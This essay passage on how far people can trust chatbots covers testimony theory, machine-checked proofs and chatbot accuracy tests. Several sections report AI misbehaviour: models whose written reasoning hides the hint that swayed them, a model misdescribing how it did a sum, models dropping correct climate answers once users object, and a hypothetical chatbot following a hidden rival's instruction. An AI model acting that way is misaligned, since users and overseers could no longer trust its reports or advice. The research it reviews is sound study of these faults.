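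Hinchman observes that a speaker can sometimes get a point across while preventing listeners from taking it as something they were told, and so avoid having to answer for it. A company does much the same with a "may make mistakes" notice, which lets it provide a chatbot's answers without inviting users to trust them. The notice is also nearly useless for deciding what to believe, because it appears under true and false answers alike. A warning that the chatbot couldn't open a particular link is far more informative, because the reader then knows which answer to doubt.

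Even a company that accepted full liability might not be giving its word in Moran's sense. Probably nobody at the company has seen the sentence about ibuprofen or considered the grounds for it. The company would be more like an insurer, which promises to pay if a house burns down but doesn't assure the owner that it won't. Accepting liability could still be some evidence of accuracy, because a company that expects to pay for false answers has a reason to prevent them. The evidence would be weak if payouts were small or victims seldom sued.

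## Understanding why something must be true

A company's promise to pay for its chatbot's mistakes may make the answers more accurate, but it doesn't help anyone see why an answer is right. The woman on warfarin can correctly believe that ibuprofen is risky without knowing what the two drugs do in her body. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what someone in her position is missing.

### The road to Larissa

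In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates imagines two guides to Larissa, a city in northern Greece. One has travelled the road and knows the way, while the other has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Both will get travellers there, so Socrates concludes that for practical purposes a correct opinion is as good a guide as knowledge.

Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more. Socrates compares correct opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor, which were so lifelike that they ran away unless their owner tied them down. Correct opinions do good while they stay, but they tend to escape unless a person ties them down by working out why they are true. The guide who has never been to Larissa might change his mind if a confident stranger pointed down another road. A friend could talk the woman out of her belief by saying that shops wouldn't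 sell ibuprofen if it were dangerous.

Immanuel Kant drew a related distinction in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). In his terms, people have historical knowledge if they learned it from experience or a teacher, and rational knowledge if they derived it from principles. His example is a student who has memorised the whole system of the philosopher Christian Wolff, including the proofs. If someone disputes one of the definitions, the student has no idea where to find another. Kant compares him to a plaster cast of a living person.

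Kant makes an exception for mathematics. He thinks what pupils learn from a mathematics teacher can count as rational knowledge, because teacher and pupil have to draw on the same principles of reason. This is plausible for a pupil who follows a proof, but not for one who copies an answer from a calculator.

Rational understanding means seeing by reasoning why a claim is true. One example is the claim that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. An odd number of coins makes pairs with one coin left over. Combining two such piles turns the two leftover coins into another pair, so the total is even. Anyone who follows this reasoning sees that the claim is true and that no two odd numbers could be an exception.

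Philosophers call a claim a necessary truth if it could not have been false under any circumstances. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin is dangerous, but this isn't a necessary truth, since human blood could have worked differently. A doctor can understand why the combination is dangerous, but not by reasoning alone.

### Lucky answers to questions with only one possible answer

Imagine a calculator that tosses a coin for every sum. On heads, the calculator prints the right answer, and on tails, it prints a number one too high. A child enters 5 + 7, the coin lands heads, and she comes to believe the answer is 12.

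She was lucky to be right, but her belief couldn't easily have been false, because 5 + 7 couldn't have been anything but 12. So whether a belief could easily have been false is the wrong test of luck for necessary truths. Horvath's second principle works better, because it concerns whether her method could easily have given her a false answer to this sum or a similar one. It could have, since she would have believed 13 just as readily.

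The likelihood ratio has the same problem, because there are no cases in which 5 + 7 isn't 12. To measure a source of necessary truths, testers have to count over many questions that look alike to the person asking. A program that confirms 95% of correct sums and 5% of incorrect ones has a ratio of 19, even though none of those sums could have come out differently. The listener's uncertainty is about which kind of sum she has in front of her. Most people would have to stop and work out whether 1,003 is a prime number, for instance. (It isn't, because it equals 17 × 59.)

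There is a real case of this in mathematics. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) describes a key theorem in the study of symmetry that is true but whose proof was wrong. Anyone who believed the theorem because of that proof held a belief that could never have been false, but their reason didn't support it. Whether they knew the theorem was true may depend on their method. Following that particular argument was a bad method, but trusting established results in a careful field may have been a good one.

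### Burge's argument from intelligible text

Tyler Burge, who defended the transmission view, argued in 1993 that reason itself gives people a right to believe what others tell them. His Acceptance Principle, as Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, states it, gives a person a general right to accept as true whatever she takes someone to be presenting as true. As with the right that Reid's successors defend, a defeater can take it away. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* gives the three premises behind it:

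1. Speech and writing are signs of propositional thought, which is thought that can be true or false.
2. Propositional thought is a sign of a rational source.
3. People can rely on rational sources to present the truth.

Burge's principle faces the same charge of gullibility as Reid's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case of Lackey's in which you see aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, which says that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You understand the sentence and have no particular reason to doubt it, but it would be odd to simply believe it. You don't know whether aliens use these words as people do, or whether the notebook is a diary or a novel.

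Chatbots give us a reason to doubt the first premise. If a program can write fluently without thinking, fluent text is a weaker sign of thought than it was when people wrote nearly every intelligible paragraph. Burge could reply that a sign that occasionally misleads is still a sign. But someone who knows she is reading a chatbot's output, and that philosophers dispute whether chatbots think, arguably already has a defeater.

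A defender could instead trace the text back to the people who wrote the training data. They were certainly thinking, so the first two premises would still hold. But the third might fail, because the chatbot may combine their words into a sentence that none of them ever presented as true. Even if chatbots do think, the third premise could still fail, because a rational source can have reasons to mislead, as a company does when it wants to sell a painkiller.

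Even if the argument succeeds, it gives the listener only a default right to believe. It doesn't show how often a source is wrong, so she can't use it to choose between two chatbots.

#### What Burge made of computer proofs

In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They had reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and used a computer to check them, because checking them by hand would have taken too long. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly experimental. In his view, people believed the theorem because a machine had printed a result and such machines are usually right.

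Burge disagreed in a 1998 paper, comparing the computer to memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician may remember that she proved an intermediate result yesterday and continue from there. She doesn't test her memory first, and her support for the result is yesterday's reasoning, not a fact about her brain. Burge argued that a computer can serve reasoning in the same way, so people may accept its printout without first collecting evidence that it is reliable. A thermometer doesn't serve reasoning in this way. The right to believe the printout doesn't guarantee that the printout is correct, and evidence of a fault in the computer would defeat that right.

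Burge once made the related claim that a speaker whose grounds for a belief are purely rational can pass those grounds on to a listener, much as memory passes them on to one's later self (Malmgren 2006). According to Graham, he had given up this claim by 2011, because listeners have to see or hear the words and so always depend partly on perception. The same presumably applies to reading a theorem off a screen. Burge kept the Acceptance Principle itself.

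The comparison with memory suits Appel and Haken's program much better than it suits a chatbot. Appel and Haken understood their program's method and could in principle have said, at any moment, which case it was checking and how. Nobody can describe a language model's work on a proof that way. But if the model writes the proof down, people can check it with a second program, and they can understand exactly how that program works.

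### Programs that check every step

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A fairly small program called the kernel does the checking. It starts from a few axioms, which are statements it takes as given, and accepts only steps that follow by fixed rules.

The kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid, whether it comes from a liar or a program with no beliefs. This check is a guarantee in the sense that it protects against error without requiring sincerity or insight, although nobody has promised to answer for the result.

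The guarantee has conditions, however. The axioms must be consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so mathematicians have to rely partly on their understanding of the axioms and long experience with them. The kernel and the computer that runs it must also work correctly. The formal theorem must mean what people think it means, which the kernel can't check because it has only the formal version.

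The last condition often fails in practice. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI (13%) did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper, though they may correctly prove something else.

An audit of a proof that Anthropic published in December 2026 tested all three conditions. The proof settles the invariant subspace problem, which is about operators on a Hilbert space. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way, and a Hilbert space has lengths and angles like ordinary space but infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such operator must keep some smaller part of the space, other than the single point at zero, within itself, and Claude built one that doesn't.

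Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) found that the formal proof uses only three standard axioms of Lean and contains no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof. The auditors ran three kernels, written in three different programming languages, and all of them accepted the proof, so a bug could have let a mistake through only if it affected all three. The auditors also unpacked the definitions in the formal theorem to make sure that it concerns Hilbert spaces. A theorem about the broader family called Banach spaces might not have been new, because mathematicians already had examples there.

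Proof checkers can't do the same for the warning about warfarin, because drug interactions don't follow from any known axioms. A checker could confirm that a dose follows from a table, but somebody still has to study patients to find out whether the table is right.

#### Certainty without an explanation

Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a much larger check. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of them. The original proof that nothing is missing from the list fills about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In 24 days, the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote it as about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

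Most of the problems they found were minor, such as misprints and errors in tables, but 34 were more serious. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they used a different argument to avoid the faulty one, and that Lean's kernel checked every step of the resulting proof.

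The check has made the classification more certain than decades of human reading had, but it doesn't by itself help anyone understand why the list is complete. Reading the code at one line a second, without a break, would take about 500 days. Someone who wants to understand the classification still has to turn to the old articles and the people who know them.

Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that Anthropic's paper on invariant subspaces is only five pages long. The company's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Other specialists can also read it and see how the operator does not map any smaller part of the space into itself. The paper can then give them an explanation in addition to the certainty of the formal check.

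The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. According to Novaknown, Claude's proof of it fills 17.4 million lines of Lean and has passed six checkers, but no human has read it and nobody can explain why it works. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they had also hoped that a proof would teach them something about primes.

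The mathematician William Thurston made a similar point about the four-colour theorem. He thought the controversy over the proof reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding" and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. An explanation is also useful in practice, because a mathematician who sees why a theorem holds can often tell which of its conditions matter, and can try the same idea on another problem.

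### Does the chatbot understand?

A chatbot might understand a proof even if its readers don't. The best evidence that it does is what it can do. People who understand a piece of mathematics can use it to solve new problems and explain their solutions, and Claude built an operator that specialists had failed to find. There are far too many possible five-page arguments for blind trial and error to have found the operator, even with a kernel to reject the failures, so something in the model must have guided the search. That is strong evidence of understanding for anyone who thinks understanding consists in abilities like these.

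Some results are less impressive than they look. Novaknown notes that Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. A model may have remembered some of those. Sometimes a person supplies part of the insight. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) is about a mathematician who worked with Claude's help, and a result like that is weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone.

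Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models form beliefs or track truth. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph of tokens, in which true and false continuations are drawn from the same distribution. They argue that a larger model has more accurate probabilities but no better access to the facts. They use the term "Epistemia" for the feeling of knowing something that people get when they accept a model's fluent answers without making any judgment themselves.

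This is a fair description of how the text comes out, but it leaves open how the model works out the probabilities. Each step can depend on all the text so far, so a model could in principle choose its next token by doing the mathematics. One could also describe a mathematician at her desk as producing one word after another, each more or less likely given the last. Where training rewards correct answers, it makes true continuations more probable than false ones.

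Their case is stronger outside mathematics. They stress that people learn through their senses and from what happens when they are wrong, while a model receives only symbols. This difference matters more for knowledge about bleeding, which starts with observing patients, than for a proof about operators, which doesn't depend on anything anyone has seen.

#### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

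*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* objects more specifically that a language model has no access to the reasons why its outputs are well founded. Chatbots now often write out reasons at length, so researchers have tested whether these explanations are faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are what produced the answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern.

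Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a related test in 2025 on models trained to reason before they answer. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

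Another Anthropic team, led by Jack Lindsey, looked inside a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the rough size of the sum, another determined that it had to end in 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as schoolchildren learn to do.

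All these models are at least a generation old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The tests are a good reason not to trust a chatbot's account of its own workings, but a weaker reason to reject the explanations themselves. Carrying the 1 is a sound way to add 36 and 59, however the model reached its answer, and a child who follows it can see why the answer is 95. People are also often wrong about why they believe something, and mathematicians regularly guess a theorem long before they can prove it.

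Faithfulness matters much more when the reader can't check the reasons. Suppose the chatbot warned the woman against ibuprofen because of a hidden instruction from a rival painkiller's maker, but gave her only medical reasons. Those reasons might all be correct, but she couldn't know that the same instruction would have produced a warning about a harmless drug.

### Learning to understand from a source that doesn't

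A chatbot's users might come to understand things with its help, whatever the chatbot itself understands. Baggio examines a principle that would rule this out for a source with no understanding. According to this principle, which applies the transmission view to understanding, a listener can come to understand something solely from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker understands it too.

His counterexample is Lilith, a high-school science teacher invented by the philosopher Federica Malfatti. When the principal asks for a seminar on climate change, Lilith reads and understands the right sources, then explains to her pupils how greenhouse gases from human activity warm the planet. Privately, she thinks the warming is natural and will reverse itself, but she teaches the scientific consensus because she thinks it is her duty. Her pupils seem to learn why the climate is warming, just as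 Stella's pupils learned that humans evolved.

Malfatti argues that Lilith understands the *theory* of climate change but not climate change itself, because she hasn't made the theory part of her own picture of the world. This is a reply to the objection that Lilith is no counterexample, since she must understand climate change to explain it so well. Baggio agrees with Malfatti, and compares Lilith to a logician who has mastered a rival school's theory of which arguments are valid, but doesn't understand validity in the way that school does. Baggio thinks that AI systems lack this fuller understanding too, because they have no point of view of their own from which to endorse anything.

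This saves the counterexample but makes it less useful for judging chatbots. Lilith grasps every step of the explanation and lacks only the conviction that it is right. Baggio also imagines a mathematical genius, modelled on the film character Will Hunting, who refuses to commit himself to anything but presents a correct proof of an old conjecture to an audience of experts. The genius also grasps every step. A sceptic who thinks chatbots grasp nothing can therefore accept both cases.

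A better test is a source that doesn't understand the argument at all. Ian, the eight-year-old who relayed instructions from an internet provider, could read his father the argument about odd numbers and coins. His father would see why the claim is true even if Ian understood none of it. His father doesn't have to rely on the understanding of whoever wrote the argument down, either. If Ian had put the sentences together by accident, his father would still see why the claim is true, because he checks each step himself.

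If that is right, Baggio's principle might be true but matter little. It covers only understanding that rests *solely* on testimony, and perhaps no understanding does, since a listener who takes facts on trust still has to see for herself how one leads to another.

Outside mathematics, the woman also has to take many of the facts on trust. If the chatbot explains what each drug does to her blood and stomach, she can see why taking both is worse than taking either, but she can't see whether the explanation is true. A tidy but false explanation would have seemed just as clear, so she needs the chatbot to be reliable about the facts as well as clear about how they fit together.

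### What people stop working out for themselves

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Angjelin Hila accepts that chatbots can pass on truths reliably and argues that this reliability is part of the danger. Hila's highest standard is reflective knowledge, which meets the internalist requirement that believers have access to the grounds for their beliefs. The paper's main example is the existence of transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections. Hila holds that nobody can justify a belief in them without understanding the proof.

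Georg Cantor's best-known argument shows that there are more decimals than whole numbers, even though there are infinitely many of both. Suppose someone claims to have a complete list of the decimals between 0 and 1, with one for each whole number. Using only 5s and 6s, you can write a new decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number on the list, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new decimal differs from every number on the list in at least one place, so the list wasn't complete. The same method works on any such list, so no list can be complete. A reader who accepts the conclusion because mathematicians do has the same true belief as one who has followed the argument, but couldn't defend it against a clever objection.

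Hila doesn't expect people to work everything out for themselves. Commuters trust engineers when they cross a bridge, and engineers trust equations that others derived. According to Hila, such trust works because in every field some people understand the reasons and keep checking them. A reliable chatbot makes that effort look unnecessary. Students may then learn less, and professionals may get worse at catching errors. Later models would also have less well-reasoned human writing to draw on.

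The paper gives reasons to expect this but doesn't measure it, and it allows that people could use chatbots in ways that improve their understanding. The effect probably depends a good deal on whether someone asks for an answer or an explanation.

Recent mathematics has also overtaken one of its premises. Hila wrote in November 2024 that language models only pass on what people have already reasoned through, and that a model's new ideas need a human explanation before they count as knowledge. By that standard, nobody knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which is hard to accept when six checkers have verified the proof. Hila could answer that people have reflective grounds for believing it, because they understand how a checker works and why valid steps from true axioms can't lead to a falsehood. But those grounds for trusting the checker would be the same for any theorem it accepted.

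The Riemann proof makes Hila's worry more serious, though. Commuters don't need to understand the bridge because an engineer does, but so far nobody understands the proof.

Losing understanding can also do harm in much simpler cases, because a reliable source helps only with the questions people think to ask. If the woman has learned only that she shouldn't take ibuprofen with warfarin, she has no reason to hesitate when a neighbour offers her an aspirin for her back. But aspirin also makes bleeding more likely, and if she had understood that this was the problem with ibuprofen, she might have thought to ask about aspirin too.

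## What reliability requires and how chatbots measure up

The woman on warfarin can't tell from one good answer whether a chatbot is reliable about drugs. A reliable source tracks the truth across a stated range of questions, with a stated rate of error. Testers can look for this from outside, whatever they think about a machine's beliefs or motives. A chatbot that people could rely on would meet five conditions:

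1. It makes few errors on a named range of questions.
2. It gives the same answer on different days, in different wordings and to different users, unless the facts or the user's circumstances differ.
3. It is only as confident as its accuracy warrants, and it declines to answer when it is too unsure.
4. The documents it cites support what it states.
5. The listener, or somebody else, can catch its errors before they do harm.

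Researchers, journalists and companies tested chatbots many times in 2025 and 2026. The failure rates they reported range from about 4% to 90%, mostly because they asked different questions and defined failure differently.

### Few errors on a named range of questions

Some of the best results are for news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions to six chatbots between 9 and 22 February 2026. They drew the questions from each day's BBC reports in six languages, so the chatbots had to search the web for the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer from five options 95.6% of the time, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, which may have helped it slightly.

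People usually ask chatbots questions without giving them answers to choose from. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the five answer options from one day's questions in April, the best systems' accuracy fell by 11% to 13%, and the average drop was 16% to 17%.

Chatbots also did fairly well against propaganda. In mid-July 2026, for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they asked a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.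 On average, the chatbots managed this about three quarters of the time.

Chatbots also failed less often than search engines, even though the measure was generous to search engines. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the falsehood, while a search failed only if every relevant result on the first page repeated it uncritically, so one sound link was enough to pass. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the search results did. Fifteen stories is a small sample, however, and another fifteen could have given a noticeably different figure.

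*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers and found a significant problem in about 45% of them. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* describes these answers as containing errors, but the journalists also assessed sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, so an answer could have a significant problem without stating anything false. Tech.co's *Study* reports that in an earlier study by the BBC alone, 51% of answers had significant issues and 19% of the answers citing BBC content had factual errors. The later study covered many more broadcasters and languages, so the fall from 51% to 45% is only weak evidence of improvement.

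In September 2026, newspapers reported that chatbots get 57% of financial questions wrong. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), a report by Saturn, which sells AI to financial advisers and so has some interest in the result. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each, and left one retired model out of the headline figure. The other models passed 54% of the time on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. Claude Opus 5, the best model, passed 61% of the time overall.

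### Why the results differ so much

A chatbot's failure rate can vary greatly depending on what counts as a failure. In May 2026, the company Forum AI published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but about 36% contained a factual error.

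| Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same-day BBC news with five options, 2026 | Picking a wrong option | 4% to 31%, depending on the chatbot |
| State propaganda, 2026 | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |
| News and current affairs, 2025 | A significant problem, including with sources or context | 45% |
| Personal finance, 2026 | Any required figure, rule, warning or deadline wrong or missing | 57% |
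| Elections, 2026 | A problem with accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| Elections, the same answers | At least one factual error | About 36% |

Saturn's standard was very strict. A chatbot that got each of ten required things right 92% of the time, independently, would pass only 43% of the time, which was also the average in the test. Randall reports that more than half of the failures were for leaving something out, while 6.1% were for inventing a rule. So roughly a third of all answers failed because they were incomplete, and about 3.5% because they invented a rule. By this standard, the chatbot's one true sentence about ibuprofen might fail too, because it didn't mention aspirin or tell the woman to ask her doctor.

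Leaving out a deadline can do as much harm as giving a false one, so strict grading is defensible. But it measures whether an answer is enough to act on, not whether its statements are true. The consumer organisation Which? graded answers to money questions more leniently, giving up to 20 marks each for accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. An answer with one gap loses a few marks under that scheme but fails outright under Saturn's. Which? found chatbots "pretty good" at searching the web and summarising what they found.

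The choice of questions matters just as much. Full Fact (2026), a fact-checking charity in the United Kingdom, published a list on 28 August of 39 major errors that chatbots had made over five months. Its staff had asked versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok about the suspicious claims, pictures and videos they were checking. For instance, ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II space mission, as real. People had made many of these fakes to fool viewers, so questions about them were much harder than ordinary ones. Google made a similar complaint about the propaganda test, calling its questions "rare" and unlike normal use. A list of errors like Full Fact's also gives no error rate without the number of right answers.

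Model versions explain some of the rest. In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 82% of the time, about twice as often as Claude Opus 5. Full Fact tested both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reached the models through an API, which is how other software connects to them, so people using the ordinary apps may get different answers. A single error rate for "chatbots" averages over systems that people wouldn't use interchangeably.

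Access to search matters most for recent events. Suzgun and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61% when they turned search off. Random guessing would score 20%. But search helps only if it finds good documents. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best setup scored 0.90 out of 1 at judging political claims when researchers supplied relevant summaries of professional fact-checks, compared with 0.27 without them. Those summaries often come close to giving the answer, so the experiment tested how well chatbots read evidence more than how well they find it.

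### How errors build up in a long answer

An accurate chatbot can still produce many answers with a mistake in them. Suppose an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

so a third of such answers contain at least one error. With 50 claims, nearly two thirds do. For 95% of the 20-claim answers to be wholly true, each claim would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

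A chatbot that relies on the wrong document may get several things wrong at once, so real errors aren't independent. The share of answers that are wholly true must lie between 60%, if no answer had more than one error, and 98%, if errors always came together.

In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, 41% of Claude's answers contained at least one false claim. If each answer had made 20 independent claims, about 97.4% of the claims would still have been true. The risk is small for someone who needs one fact from such an answer, but large for someone working out a tax bill, where each step depends on the one before.

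### How many right answers are enough?

A perfect score on a short test shows less than it seems to. Suppose someone wants to show that a chatbot's error rate on questions about pairs of drugs is below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the tester needs that chance to be at most 5%:

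*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

So the chatbot must answer about 3,000 questions without an error. If it makes one error, the test needs about 4,700 questions in total. As a rule of thumb, *n* right answers in a row show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*. A perfect score on 30 questions therefore rules out only error rates above about 10%.

Asking a chatbot the same question 3,000 times doesn't give 3,000 independent trials, because one that has learned a myth about a drug will repeat it. The questions also have to be a fair sample of what people ask, and the result holds only for the model tested.

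People trust pharmacists without testing them on 3,000 pairs of drugs, partly because they know how pharmacists train, and partly because a pharmacist who gets the common questions right has probably learned the subject in an orderly way. People have less reason to infer the same about a chatbot that gets those questions right, so chatbots need more testing.

### The same answer on different days and in different words

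Full Fact has also tested consistency directly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* puts the number of models at five. The staff marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

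Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods around the more sensitive questions. The chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. They had more trouble with facts that had changed. They sometimes gave an old figure or policy as current, and a chatbot that gives the same outdated answer every day is still consistent.

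The chatbots also tended to give one answer for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. People in Cardiff and London, for example, should get different answers about what they will pay for a prescription. A reliable chatbot's answers should change with facts such as where the user lives, but not with the user's phrasing or opinions.

Phrasing caused much bigger failures in the BBC news test. Suzgun and colleagues rewrote some questions to include a subtle mistake of the kind a person might make when half-remembering a story. Chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored between 19% and 70% on these, and the worst of them went along with the mistake 64% of the time. Noticing the mistake and finding the right answer were partly separate abilities. The chatbot that noticed most often, 80% of the time, came second for accuracy,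 behind one that noticed 59% of the time but was better at finding the right article.

Pushback from users can have a similar effect. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which every model tested abandoned accurate answers about climate after users objected.

Reliability also depends on the user's language. In the BBC test, accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English.

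Users can find errors by checking whether a chatbot's answers are consistent. Suppose a chatbot has a 90% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly, independently each time. Taking the majority of three answers raises that to 97.2%. But if another chatbot always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, asking it again doesn't help. Both chatbots are 90% accurate on a test that asks each question once, so testers have good reason to ask more than once, as Saturn and Full Fact did.

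### Knowing when not to answer

Recent tests give little evidence that chatbots decline to answer when they should. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes a test of five chatbots on a total of 250 health questions. The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only twice. They did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, so confidence that matched their accuracy would have varied by subject. Randall likewise reports that wrong financial answers had the same fluent, authoritative tone as right ones.

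Developers have made chatbots more likely to answer questions. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, chatbots declined 31% of NewsGuard's questions about false news stories in August 2024 and none in August 2025, while the share of responses that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that the chatbots also gained web access, and that both changes made them more useful for some questions.

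If all the other responses were sound, the share of sound answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. But among the responses that gave an answer, the share that repeated a falsehood rose from about 26% to 35%, so a person who relied only on those answers was worse off. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, and for a question about warfarin a wrong answer does a good deal more.

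Some testers treat every refusal as a failure. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Such refusals are a failing in a news source, but they don't spread falsehoods. They also differ from admissions of ignorance, because they depend on the subject and not on how likely the chatbot is to be wrong. A tester could distinguish refusals based on subject from admissions of ignorance by making the chatbot answer the questions it had declined and checking whether it gets more of those wrong than of the others.

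A warning can also come too late to help. When NPR asked Meta AI about a false story that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, the chatbot attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The warning that it couldn't find official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph.

These tests mostly recorded tone and refusals, so they don't measure calibration directly. GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions, which shows that a chatbot can withhold answers when its developers want it to.

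### Citations that support the answer

A chatbot that cites a document can go wrong by choosing a bad document or by misreporting a good one. In the BBC news test, more than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or no relevant source. When the chatbots found the right article, they almost always got the right answer from it. The BBC is prominent on the web and easy to search, so Suzgun and colleagues expect chatbots to do worse with less prominent outlets.

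Longer answers contain more misreporting. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about 1 in 9 factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. A small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest had no citation. An unsupported claim may still be true, but readers can't use the citations to check it.

References in health answers were worse. In the test that BMJ Future Health describes, the average reference list was 40% complete, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list. Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 30% to 50% of individual statements in medical answers lacked adequate support from their sources.

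Good sources don't guarantee a good answer. Claude had the best average source quality in Forum AI's test, but still made a false claim in more than four out of ten answers. An accurate citation doesn't help either if the cited document is false. NewsGuard reports that DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's people had signed a petition to impeach their president. A reader who followed the link would have found the claim there, so she would also have had to know something about Sputnik to check the answer.

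### Errors that somebody can catch

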